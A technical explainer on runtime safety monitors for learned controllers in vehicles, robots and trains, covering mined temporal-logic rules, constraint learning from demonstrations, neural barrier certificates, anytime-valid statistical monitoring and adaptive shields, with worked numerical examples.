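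This method is called simulated annealing, and T is its temperature. If a new formula scores 0.1 worse than the current one, the search accepts it 90% of the time at T = 1 but only 14% of the time at T = 0.05. The search can therefore move away from a mediocre formula early on and make only small improvements later.

The cost function matters most when unsafe runs are rare. It adds up two costs, one for safe runs that the formula rejects and one for unsafe runs that it accepts. Each has the form

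m + r/2 + (2 if m > 0.7).

Here m is the share of that class that the formula gets wrong, and r is the average size of the robustness value on those runs, with all variables rescaled to between 0 and 1. A formula that accepts every run gets only 15% of the car-following runs wrong, but these include all the unsafe ones, so its loss is at least 1 + 2 = 3. A formula that misses 20% of the unsafe runs and rejects 5% of the safe ones, with r = 0.1 for both classes, has a loss of 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.35.

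Nesterini and colleagues divided the training runs into ten batches of 200 and mined one formula from each. They added the ten formulas' robustness values and predicted danger if the sum was not positive. The result can differ from a majority vote. For example, if three formulas give +0.02, +0.03 and −0.40, a majority vote predicts "safe", but the sum is −0.35, which predicts "unsafe". A second version used only the formula whose robustness had the largest absolute value.

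The table compares both versions with three earlier methods. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that caused an alarm.

| Method | Car-following: precision / recall | Cones: precision / recall | Training hours: car-following / cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten formulas, summed robustness | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.96 | 16.0 / 1.3 |
| Ten formulas, largest robustness | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.87 | 16.0 / 1.3 |
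| Decision trees, majority vote | 0 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.14 |
| STL formulas from decision trees | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | under 0.001 |
| STL formulas by enumeration | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.33 / 0.04 | 1.8 / 0.5 |

In the car-following task, the mined formulas detected an average of 53 of the 69 unsafe test runs, with about three false alarms among the 331 safe runs. The decision trees detected none of the unsafe runs, but their accuracy was still about 83% because 83% of the runs were safe.

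Much of this difference comes from how the methods count errors. Nesterini and colleagues explain that the earlier methods minimise the total number of mistakes, so always predicting "safe" scores well when danger is rare. The trees also received only 15 steps at a time, because training on longer stretches did not finish. The experiment did not include trees trained with a heavier penalty for missed dangers, which Torfah and colleagues had used for TaxiNet. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for the cost function than for choosing formulas over trees.

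The mined monitor is not sound, since it missed 16 of the 69 unsafe runs. The test was also easier than real operation, because the ten formulas together gave only one verdict per run, 100 steps before the end. On the road, nobody knows when a run will end, so the monitor has to give a verdict at every step and has far more chances to raise a false alarm. With only 50 steps of warning, prediction in the cone task was perfect, but Nesterini and colleagues suspect this may be too late to avoid the crash.

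### A readable rule about black pixels

The decision trees had between one and two hundred nodes in the car-following task and 30 to 120 in the cone task. A mined formula has at most seven parts, although anyone who wants to understand the whole monitor has to read ten formulas and consider how their values add up. One of the car-following formulas was

F[321, ∞) G(black pixels < 37.6).

The learned constraint requires that, from some point after step 321, the image always contains fewer than 38 black pixels. Nesterini and colleagues find this plausible because a safe follower should not get too close to a black object.

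In a finite recording, a condition holds from some point until the end exactly when it holds at the last step, since the last step can itself be that point. For any run that lasts beyond step 321, the formula therefore only tests whether the last available image has fewer than 38 black pixels.

Black pixels are a proxy for closeness to a dark object, which is itself a proxy for an approaching crash. At dusk, every image might contain more than 38 black pixels, while a car about to hit a white van might record almost none. An engineer can suspect both problems from reading the formula, which would be much harder with a tree of 150 nodes, but can't tell from the formula how often the proxy fails. Experiments with human readers are needed to test whether people interpret such formulas correctly.

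The rule mined for the cones was harder to read at first, because part of it tested whether the number of orange pixels was negative. After Nesterini and colleagues removed this impossible condition by hand, the rule required the box around the second-largest detected object to be at least a certain size near the end of the run. They think the rule works because a small or missing second box means the car has not yet recognised all three cones.

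### Learning how the system behaves

Engineers can also learn a model of how the system moves from state to state and calculate the danger from that, instead of mining a rule. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden Markov models. Such a model has a list of states, a probability for each move between states, and a probability for each observation in each state. From the observations so far, the monitor calculates the risk that the system will violate its safety requirement within the next h steps. It raises an alarm if the risk exceeds a threshold.

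Probabilities estimated from a few runs can be badly wrong, so Skurka and colleagues learn a range for each one. Suppose that a vehicle waits beside a runway in 90 recorded steps and drives onto it after 9 of them. Let the range start at 0.01 to 0.99, and let this starting range count as much as ten observations. The new limits are

(10 × 0.01 + 9)/(10 + 90) = 0.091 and (10 × 0.99 + 9)/(10 + 90) = 0.189.

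If the recordings never include a waiting vehicle, the probability range remains 0.01 to 0.99. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with the probability ranges, so its estimates are most conservative where data are scarce.

In a simulation of two robots that might collide, a model with single estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the model with ranges almost always overestimated it. With enough data the ranges converge on the true probabilities, but only if the learner starts with the right list of states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some state variables in a snakes-and-ladders test, the model with ranges underestimated some risks too. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every method produced estimates far from the best possible ones. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations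 were much rarer in this model. Learning an airport model twice as large did not finish in 12 hours.

A mined formula depends on the safety requirement used to label the runs, so a new requirement means labelling and mining again. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a network to estimate the robustness of 70 simple formulas from images. Each formula applies "always" or "at some point" to one of seven quantities, such as the clearance in front, over one of five periods of up to 16 past steps. The robustness of any "and" or "or" combination of these formulas can then be computed by taking minima and maxima, without retraining. A margin calibrated on separate runs turns each estimate into a lower bound that holds with at least 90% probability if new runs resemble those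 used for calibration.

Hoxha and colleagues tested the monitor on Waymo traffic recordings, which they rendered as small overhead images. The front clearance was adequate throughout, and the monitor could certify this over 16 steps at 85.5% of the moments tested. When the guarantee had to cover a whole 8.8-second scene instead of one random moment, the share fell to 40.7%. People write the safety formula and can express it in terms of clearance instead of black pixels, but a neural network that nobody can read estimates the clearance. The formulas refer only to the past, so the monitor does not predict violations.

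### What a careful demonstrator avoids

Recordings of skilled drivers contain few or no crashes, but they do contain detours, which the drivers probably had a reason to take. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, use such detours to infer constraints. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a known cost, such as path length, while obeying an unknown constraint. Any lower-cost path that the system could physically follow must then break the constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

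The method generates many of these more efficient paths. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of unsafe cells that includes at least one cell from every more efficient path and none from the demonstrated paths. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) introduced this grid version. Because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, Chou and colleagues added a version for constraints whose general shape engineers already know.

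Several constraints usually fit the same demonstrations. Take a robot that moves from S to G on the following grid, one cell up, down, left or right at a time, in as few moves as possible:

```
T1   T2   T3   T4
S    M1   M2   G
B1   B2   B3   B4
```

The demonstrator goes over the top, through T1, T2, T3 and T4, which takes five moves. The only shorter path goes straight through M1 and M2 and takes three. M1, M2 or both must therefore be unsafe, which gives three possibilities. A path through the bottom row also takes five moves, so the demonstrator had no reason to prefer it even if it was safe. Each of the four bottom cells may therefore be safe or unsafe, so 3 × 2⁴ = 48 constraints fit the demonstration, and no cell is unsafe in all of them.

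More information rules out some of the possible constraints. Suppose a second demonstration goes from B2 through M1 to T2. B2 and M1 are then safe, so M2 must be unsafe. B1, B3 and B4 could each still be safe or unsafe, so the number of possible constraints falls to eight. If engineers also know that the unsafe region is a single rectangle, only two are left: M2 alone, or M2 with B3.

A learner might choose whichever of these two constraints has fewer unsafe cells. Chou and colleagues allow such preferences but note that the result then no longer comes with a guarantee. Here, the preference selects the constraint that marks only M2 as unsafe, which is also the more permissive one. If B3 is unsafe too, this constraint is unsound.

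A cautious learner can instead keep only the conclusions that hold under every constraint that fits the data. To test a cell, Chou and colleagues assume it is safe and check whether any constraint still fits. If none does, the cell must be unsafe. They prove that when the unsafe region's shape is unknown, this test can identify only unsafe states within one step's travel of the region's edge. A path that goes deeper must first pass through this outer layer, which is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided the path.

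The inference also depends on the demonstrator's competence. If demonstrators may exceed the lowest possible cost by up to a fraction δ, only paths that cost less than the demonstrated cost divided by 1 + δ are certain to be unsafe. In the grid, 5/(1 + δ) must exceed 3, so the conclusion about M1 and M2 holds for any δ below 67%. The conclusion fails if the learner has the wrong cost function. For example, a demonstrator who merely dislikes the bumpy floor in M1 would take the same detour.

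### Boxes around the demonstrations

A one-class decision tree can learn a constraint without comparing the demonstrations to more efficient paths, because it treats everything outside the demonstrated behaviour as forbidden. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) uses such trees to draw boxes around the demonstrated states and converts the boxes into a logical formula. In its small navigation example, experts travel from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9) around an obstacle. The tree encloses their paths in two boxes, one with x from 0.1 to 0.7 and y from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other with x from 0.7 to 0.9 and y from 0.1 to 0.9.

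The space outside the boxes gives six rules. Baert and colleagues train an agent to reach the goal and count how often it breaks each rule. They keep the rules it often breaks, reasoning that a region the agent often enters but experts avoid is probably dangerous. The one remaining rule forbids y > 0.3 while x is between 0.1 and 0.7. It is easy to read, but it covers all the space above the experts' path, whether or not the obstacle extends that far. The argument for safety also assumes that the learned region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside, but the two boxes in this example form an L, which is not convex.

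The learned rules depend on the task as well as the hazards. Baert and colleagues had a simulated robot either drive to a goal or push a box to it, avoiding the same kind of hazard in both tasks. Rules learned from driving were too permissive for pushing, leading to an average safety cost of 54.5, compared with 26.2 for rules learned from pushing. Rules learned from pushing were too strict for driving. They reduced the safety cost of driving from 27.9 to 4.5, but the reward for reaching the goal fell from 13.9 to 0.5.

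### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can represent the constraint as a neural network. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe a widely used form of it as a repeated game:

1. Train an agent to collect as much reward as possible under the current constraint. At first there is none.
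2. Choose a new constraint that penalises what the agent does as heavily as possible compared with what the demonstrator does.
3. Repeat with the new constraint.

Step 2 chooses the constraint c that maximises J(agent, c) − J(demonstrator, c), where J is the total penalty along a run. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on this procedure to train neural barrier functions.

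Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the procedure recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable. This set is larger than the set of failures themselves, such as the locations of trees in a forest, which researchers often assume the procedure recovers. A demonstrator who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting one is unavoidable. Avoiding the trees therefore leads to the same behaviour as avoiding those states, so we cannot tell from safe demonstrations which constraint the demonstrator was following.

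A constraint learned from demonstrations can exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable. This is useful at runtime, because an enforcer must keep the system out of those states too. But which states the constraint excludes depends on the system that produced the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator's car brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. Even if learned accurately, the constraint allows the car to travel at 20 m/s when it is 50 m from an obstacle. If engineers transfer the constraint to a car that brakes at only 3 m/s² and needs 76.7 m to stop, it allows states from which that car cannot avoid a crash.

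Training the agent in step 1 can be dangerous, because the agent may break the unknown constraint while it explores. Some methods use fixed recordings instead, but they still need recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. The method learns a model of how the system moves from these demonstrations, then uses the model to generate nearby runs that would have earned more reward. It treats these synthetic runs as examples of what the demonstrator avoided.

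Zhang and colleagues also use a mathematical property of optimal paths. If a small change to the path would have increased the reward and the system could have made it, then a constraint must have prevented it. Let c ≤ 0 be the constraint, and let λ ≥ 0 measure how strongly the constraint holds the path back. An optimal path satisfies

λ · c = 0,

so λ can be positive only where c = 0, on the boundary. Places where the demonstrator passed up reward therefore indicate where the boundary lies. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that use fixed recordings, and the resulting controllers were safer. The model of the system's motion comes from the demonstrations alone, so its predictions become less reliable farther away from them.

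### Failures and states missing from the data

Suppose one kind of failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs. The probability that 2,000 training runs contain no example of it is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.82, and for 400 test runs it is 0.96. The learner will probably never encounter the failure, and the test scores will not show that it was missing from the training data.

A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, also falls when failures are rarer. The car-following monitor caught 77% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms in slightly under 1% of the safe ones, which gave it a precision of 95%. If the same rates held on roads where one run in 1,000 is unsafe, 100,000 runs would produce 77 correct alarms and about 840 false ones, and precision would fall to about 8%.

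Engineers can add more failures to the training data, but a simulator produces only the kinds of failure its designers made possible. Torfah and colleagues could discover the effect of skid marks because the flight simulator happened to draw them. Nesterini and colleagues used two simulated driving tasks, and their method assumes that the same situation always produces the same sensor data, which leaves out random sensor noise.

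Demonstrations leave a similar gap, because a region that no demonstrator entered may be dangerous or may just have been one they had no reason to enter. A one-class tree forbids all such regions, while pruning its rules permits those that the agent did not try to enter during training. A Markov model with ranges applies worst-case assumptions to moves missing from the recordings, but only between states that its designers listed. Whether a state outside the recordings is allowed therefore depends mainly on which of these methods the engineers chose.

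## Learned constraints that can be proved or statistically tested

Sceptics object that a learned constraint deserves no more trust than the main controller it guards. Engineers distrust the controller because it was learned from data, and so was the constraint. By the same reasoning, adding another learned component to guard the constraint would only raise the same problem again.

A learned controller is hard to trust because nobody can fully check it, not because it was learned. Engineers would have the same trouble with a hand-written controller of equal complexity, and little trouble with a two-parameter controller fitted to data. Nobody can write down everything that "drive well" requires, but a constraint is correct if a few inequalities hold in every state. If a program with no learned components checks those inequalities, it doesn't matter that the constraint was learned.

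In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) trained a switch between an untrusted controller and a safe one. The switch earned a reward of 1 for every step under the untrusted controller and received a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. With a discount factor of 0.995, no run can earn more than 200. For runs of 150 steps, the prescribed penalty is 424, which discounting reduces to 200 by the last step, still enough to cancel any reward the run could have earned. Miller and colleagues prove that the best possible switch under these rewards is safe whenever a safe one exists.

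However, reinforcement learning does not guarantee the best possible switch. Miller and colleagues evaluated the network after each round of training and kept the best-performing version among those that were safe in simulation. That version stayed safe in their driving and flight scenarios, including some with starting conditions absent from its training. But engineers could collect the same kind of evidence for the untrusted controller, so the objection still applies to this guard.

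### What a barrier function must satisfy

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state three conditions that a barrier function h must meet:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x
- dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)) for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0

The first two conditions place every starting state inside the envelope and every unsafe state outside it. The third is the inequality that barrier filters enforce, with α again an increasing function that is zero at zero. For a system that moves in discrete steps, it becomes

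if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(f(x)) ≥ 0,

where f gives the next state. A function that proves a property in this way is a certificate, and a neural certificate is one that a neural network computes.

### Propose, search for a counterexample, retrain

*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) finds barrier certificates with a loop between two programs. A learner proposes a function, and a verifier either proves that the function meets the conditions for a barrier certificate or returns a state where it violates them. The learner adds that state to its data and proposes a new function. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

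Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, and each control cycle turns a sideways offset of x metres into one of x² metres. The controller reduces small offsets and increases large ones, so 0.5 m becomes 0.25 m, but 1.2 m becomes 1.44 m. The robot starts within 0.5 m of the centre line, and the wall is at 1.9 m. The learner looks for a function h(x) = c − x, so it only has to choose c.

1. The learner needs h to be at least zero at 0.5 m and negative at 1.9 m. It tries the midpoint, c = 1.2.
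2. The verifier looks for an offset of at most 1.2 m that leads to one above 1.2 m. It returns 1.15 m, which leads to 1.32 m.
3. The learner must now either exclude 1.15 m or admit 1.32 m. It excludes 1.15 m and tries the midpoint between 0.5 and 1.15, c = 0.825.
4. The verifier finds no counterexample, because offsets up to 0.825 m lead to at most 0.68 m. The loop ends with a proof.

If the learner had allowed 1.32 m instead, the verifier would have found another counterexample, because every threshold between 1 m and the wall fails. All thresholds from 0.5 to 1 m are sound. The loop stops at the first sound threshold it finds and has no preference for more permissive ones, so here it excludes 17.5 cm of safe offset.

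In practice, the learner adjusts the weights of a neural network instead of one threshold. The verifier is usually an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It searches for a state that satisfies the negated conditions, meaning one in which the certificate fails. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses two such solvers. Z3 handles only polynomials. dReal also handles trigonometric and exponential terms, but it may report a false counterexample where a condition holds by less than a small tolerance. With c = 1, for instance, it could report the offset of exactly 1 m as a counterexample, even though that offset never grows. Such errors slow the learning or make the constraint less permissive, but a certificate that dReal accepts is still correct.

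The learner therefore does not have to be reliable. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the learner's contribution as an educated guess. However, the loop may never end, because the verifier can keep finding new counterexamples.

The proof applies to f, the equation for the robot's motion. If the floor is slippery and the true equation is 1.3x², an offset of 0.825 m grows to 0.88 m, and the certificate is wrong for that floor. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) adapts the loop to run on sampled data for systems without a known closed-form equation.

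### Where proofs stop scaling

SMT solvers become slow as networks and state spaces grow. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster approach. The verifier calculates a guaranteed lower bound on an expression over a region. If the bound is positive, the condition being checked holds everywhere in the region. If not, it splits the region and tries again.

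For the corridor robot with c = 0.825, suppose that the margin h may shrink by at most half in each cycle, which is a discrete version of the barrier inequality. The verifier has to show that

h(x²) − h(x)/2 = 0.4125 + x/2 − x² ≥ 0

for every x from 0 to 0.825. A crude lower bound combines the smallest x/2 with the largest x². Over the whole interval this gives −0.27, which proves nothing. The left half gives 0.24 and the right half −0.06. Splitting the right half again gives 0.24 and 0.04, so three intervals complete the proof. The tool that Li and colleagues describe uses tighter, linear bounds and processes tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor.

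The number of regions still tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In a grid example from Henzinger and colleagues, if the required precision takes 100 points along one variable, two variables take 10,000 points and six take a trillion. Larger networks add to the computation. For a satellite with six state variables, a verifier built for ReLU barrier functions needed 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for four such layers. It gave no answer within two hours for eight layers of 16 neurons, but it rejected an even deeper network in six seconds because a single counterexample is enough to refute a certificate.

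Some systems have a structure that avoids this growth. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) considers monotone systems, in which a larger state now never leads to a smaller state later. It also requires that every state larger than an unsafe one is unsafe too. The verifier then needs to check only the worst corner of each region. The corridor robot meets both conditions. An offset of 0.825 m leads to 0.68 m, so every smaller offset leads to at most 0.68 m, and one query is enough. Under mild conditions on how the regions divide the space, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. The method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, where competing methods did not converge or ran out of memory.

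Alavi and colleagues need a simulator that they can query at any state, but not the system's equations. They must also know beforehand that the system is monotone. A car braking towards an obstacle is monotone because being closer or faster now can only make it closer or faster later. Steering around the obstacle is not monotone, because moving left helps on one side of the obstacle and hurts on the other. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which may allow the method to be used on more systems.

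### Verifying only the region ahead

A system visits very little of its state space. In the grid example, checking the states along a single run takes about 100 points, however many variables there are. Henzinger and colleagues therefore verify the certificate while the system operates, and only where it could soon go:

1. From the current state and the known limits on the control inputs, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time.
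2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system carries on.
3. Otherwise the monitor finds where the boundary h = 0 lies between the current state and the unsafe one. It checks the barrier conditions there and along the neighbouring boundary inside the region.
4. If a condition fails, the monitor calls a fallback.

A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each one, so every check involves only a small set of linear inequalities. If the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds, a check may take up to 0.1 seconds, and its result must remain valid until the next check finishes, up to 0.2 seconds after the observation. To guarantee 20 seconds of warning, the monitor therefore has to look 20.2 seconds ahead.

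Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor in 323 simulated runs, with random starting states, of a satellite that approaches another and must stay within a safe region. For the eight-layer network that had exhausted the two-hour limit, the monitor found violations of the barrier conditions in 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control cycle.

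Such a violation means that the certificate is wrong somewhere the satellite could go, not that the satellite would have left the safe region. A longer horizon includes more places that the satellite could reach but never visits. A shorter horizon may leave the fallback too little time, especially if the satellite is already near the boundary. The monitor does not need access to the controller, but it does need a correct model of the motion and correct limits on the inputs, so it would not detect that a thruster had become weaker than the model assumes.

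### Certificates about averages

To notice a wrong model, a monitor has to compare the certificate with what the system actually does. Random disturbances such as gusts complicate this, because one bad step may be due to chance. Certificates for random systems therefore make claims about averages. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a function B that measures danger, so its sign runs opposite to that of h:

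- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere
- B(x) ≥ 1 outside the safe set
- E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) for every x in the safe set, where E is the expected value

If B starts at 0.02, the system stays in the safe set forever with probability at least 0.98. This is because the average of B over many runs cannot rise above 0.02, and it would if B reached 1 in more than 2% of them.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider family of related certificates, including some that prove a system will eventually reach a target. In the paper's example, a robot climbs towards a target. At each step it moves 1 cm forward with probability 3/4 or slips 1 cm back with probability 1/4, so its distance from the target falls by 0.5 cm per step on average. The certificate is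 valid only if this average decrease holds. On a steeper slope than the model assumed, the robot slips more often and the certificate is no longer valid.

### An alarm that stays valid whenever one stops

An ordinary significance test assumes that the engineer fixes the number of observations in advance. If the engineer tests every new batch at the 5% level and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm reaches 64% after 20 independent batches. A test is anytime-valid if its false-alarm rate stays within its stated limit no matter when or why the engineer stops.

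Giacobbe and colleagues obtain this property by treating the test as a series of bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. A forward step scores −1/4 and a slip scores +3/4. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and the step then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × score. With λ = 0.4, a forward step multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and a slip multiplies it by 1.3. If the certificate is right, the expected factor is

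0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1.3 = 1,

so the monitor cannot expect to gain, whichever stakes it chooses.

The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the robot slips 10 times in 40 steps, as the certificate predicts, the wealth is 1.3¹⁰ × 0.9³⁰ = 0.58. If it slips 20 times, the wealth is 1.3²⁰ × 0.9²⁰ = 23, which triggers an alarm. Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% over the entire run, however long it lasts. If the wealth could reach 20 with a probability above 1/20 under a valid certificate, a gambler who stopped at that moment would have an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible with fair bets.

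The 5% limit applies only to false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet it, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the certificate is valid. How often the monitor detects an invalid certificate depends on its stakes, which it sets by predicting the next score from earlier ones. Giacobbe and colleagues compared a version that weights all stored scores equally with one that gives more weight to scores from nearby states. They altered three simulated systems so that their certificates became invalid, and ran each setting 50 times.

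| Change to the system | Observations where the certificate fails | Alarms with equal weights | Alarms with more weight on nearby states | Median delay with more weight on nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 24.9% | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 3,043 observations |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 37.6% | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 732 observations |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | – |
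| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 28,507 observations |
| Controller's input 5% weaker | 100% | 19 of 50 | 16 of 50 | – |
| Controller's input 20% weaker | 100% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 2,264 observations |

In the building and the tanks, the certificate failed in some regions but held on average along the run, so equal weights hid the failure. The controller with 5% weaker input violated the certificate at every step, but in most runs by too little to distinguish from noise. Giacobbe and colleagues also derive how many observations are enough to guarantee detection with a chosen probability. This number grows with the inverse square of the violation's strength, so a violation half as strong needs about four times as many observations. Such delays matter in practice, since 28,507 observations take about 48 minutes at ten per second.

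The monitor requires observations of the state and a known limit on how far the certificate's value can fall between two observations, but no model of the altered system. Without that limit, a single bet could make the monitor's wealth negative.

### Stopping a robot arm

Cao and colleagues apply the same kind of test to learned barrier functions. Their threshold can change during a run. In their simulated benchmarks, it fell from about 1,090 to 20 by step 400, so that brief fluctuations early in a run would not raise an alarm. With valid certificates, they ran the system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states, and the highest alarm rate for any state was 0.1%, against a permitted 5%. They also tested two invalid certificates. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 80% of starting states with a certificate that a new disturbance had made invalid, and for 78% with one that was wrong from the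 beginning.

The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the disturbed system's runs, although the system never left its safe set. Cao and colleagues state that the monitor detects evidence against the certificate and does not predict danger. Runs can also become unsafe without contradicting the certificate, because a valid certificate with B = 0.3 at the start allows up to 30% of runs to become unsafe.

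In another experiment, a learned policy controlled a robot arm from camera images and spoken-style instructions, with tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Cao and colleagues introduced six faults, such as rotating the motion commands or pushing the hand with a constant force, and recorded 180 runs. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of them. Locking the joints when an alarm went off reduced this to 19, while completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. There were no alarms in runs without a fault. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm.

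Here the threshold started low and rose later, which speeds up detection but weakens the guarantee. The nominal false-alarm limit was 10%, but the theorem guarantees only that the rate stays below about 27% for this threshold. A constant threshold keeps the 10% limit, but 40 runs left the workspace with it, instead of 19. The limit also applies to each run separately, so a robot that performs thousands of runs will have some false alarms even with a perfect certificate, unless engineers divide the permitted rate among the runs.

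This monitor does not require the system's equations or the distribution of the disturbances. It only partly addresses the sceptic's objection, because it gives no reason to trust a new certificate and can only show, after some delay, that the certificate should not have been trusted.

### Proving the form and learning the parameters

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes the constraint as a formula with open parameters and proves it once for all parameter values that satisfy certain bounds. During operation, the system learns only the bounds from data.

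In one example, a train at position x with speed v must stop before point e. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield has a lower bound θ₋ on θ and an upper bound φ₊ on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least θ₋B − φ₊. While this rate is positive, the envelope is

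x + v²/(2(θ₋B − φ₊)) ≤ e.

If a train is travelling at 20 m/s and B = 1 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration under the cautious bounds θ₋ = 0.6 and φ₊ = 0.1 is 0.5 m/s², so the train can stop within 400 m. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 0.85 m/s² and the train can stop within about 235 m.

The expert must prove that the envelope contains no unsafe state, that every permitted action keeps the train inside it, and that at least one action is always available. Tightening a bound must also never shrink the envelope, or new knowledge could turn a safe state into a forbidden one. A program called a proof assistant can check each step of these proofs.

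The rules for learning the bounds need proofs of their own. Suppose that the track's slope adds an unknown acceleration, which changes by at most k per metre of track. A measurement taken at distance D from the train then gives the upper bound

measured value + kD + noise.

Nobody knows the noise in a particular measurement, so the shield replaces it with a value that the noise exceeds only with a small probability ε. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² and ε of one in a million, this value is 0.95 m/s² for a single measurement and 0.19 m/s² for the average of 25. But the 25 measurements come from a longer stretch of track, so the average distance D may be greater. A learned inference policy chooses which measurements to combine and how much risk ε to accept each time.

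Two rules stop this policy from undermining the proof. First, each risk it accepts is deducted from a fixed safety budget, and once the budget is spent, the bounds can no longer change. Second, the policy must choose which measurements to use before seeing their values, and it may use each one only once. Otherwise it could keep only the most favourable measurements, much as a planner can retry until a noisy monitor accepts its proposal. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the safety budget, however badly the learned policies choose. The controller and the inference policy can both be untrusted neural networks, and their poor choices reduce only performance.

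Feng and colleagues compared agents with this adaptive shield, a shield with fixed bounds, and no shield. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, the agent without a shield crashed 987 times during training and 25 times in later tests, averaged over repeated experiments. Neither shielded agent crashed. The adaptive shield inferred whether the other aircraft was following the collision-avoidance rules, and could then allow gentler manoeuvres. The agent using it scored 6.6 in tests, compared with 6.7 without a shield and 4.5 with fixed bounds. In another simulation, a robot with a lamp had to find a bridge across a river at night. With fixed bounds it never learned to cross, but with the adaptive shield it learned to walk along the bank until the lamp lit up the bridge.

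The simulations satisfied the theorem's assumptions and, as it predicts, had no crashes. The theorem applies to a real train only if the train obeys the expert's equation for some fixed θ and φ and its sensor noise follows the stated distribution. If the rails ice over halfway through a journey, θ changes, and the bounds the shield inferred on dry rails overstate how well the train can brake.

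## Deriving runtime limits from assume-guarantee contracts

A safety proof like the one for the train's shield depends on conditions, and an assume-guarantee contract states them separately for each component of a system. The contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what the component may assume about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees if A holds. For example, a car's braking component could assume that the distance reading is off by at most 3 m and guarantee that the car stops before the obstacle. The assumption then becomes a requirement on the neural network that supplies the reading.

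### Proving one half and monitoring the other

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide an autonomous system into two parts. M₁ contains the controller and the vehicle's motion, which engineers can model. M₂ contains the camera and the neural network that interprets its images. Let P be the safety property, and let ⟨A, M, P⟩ mean that every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The basic proof rule is

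if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩,

where ∥ means that the two parts run together and "true" is an assumption that always holds. In words, if M₁ is safe under assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A in all circumstances, then the whole system is safe.

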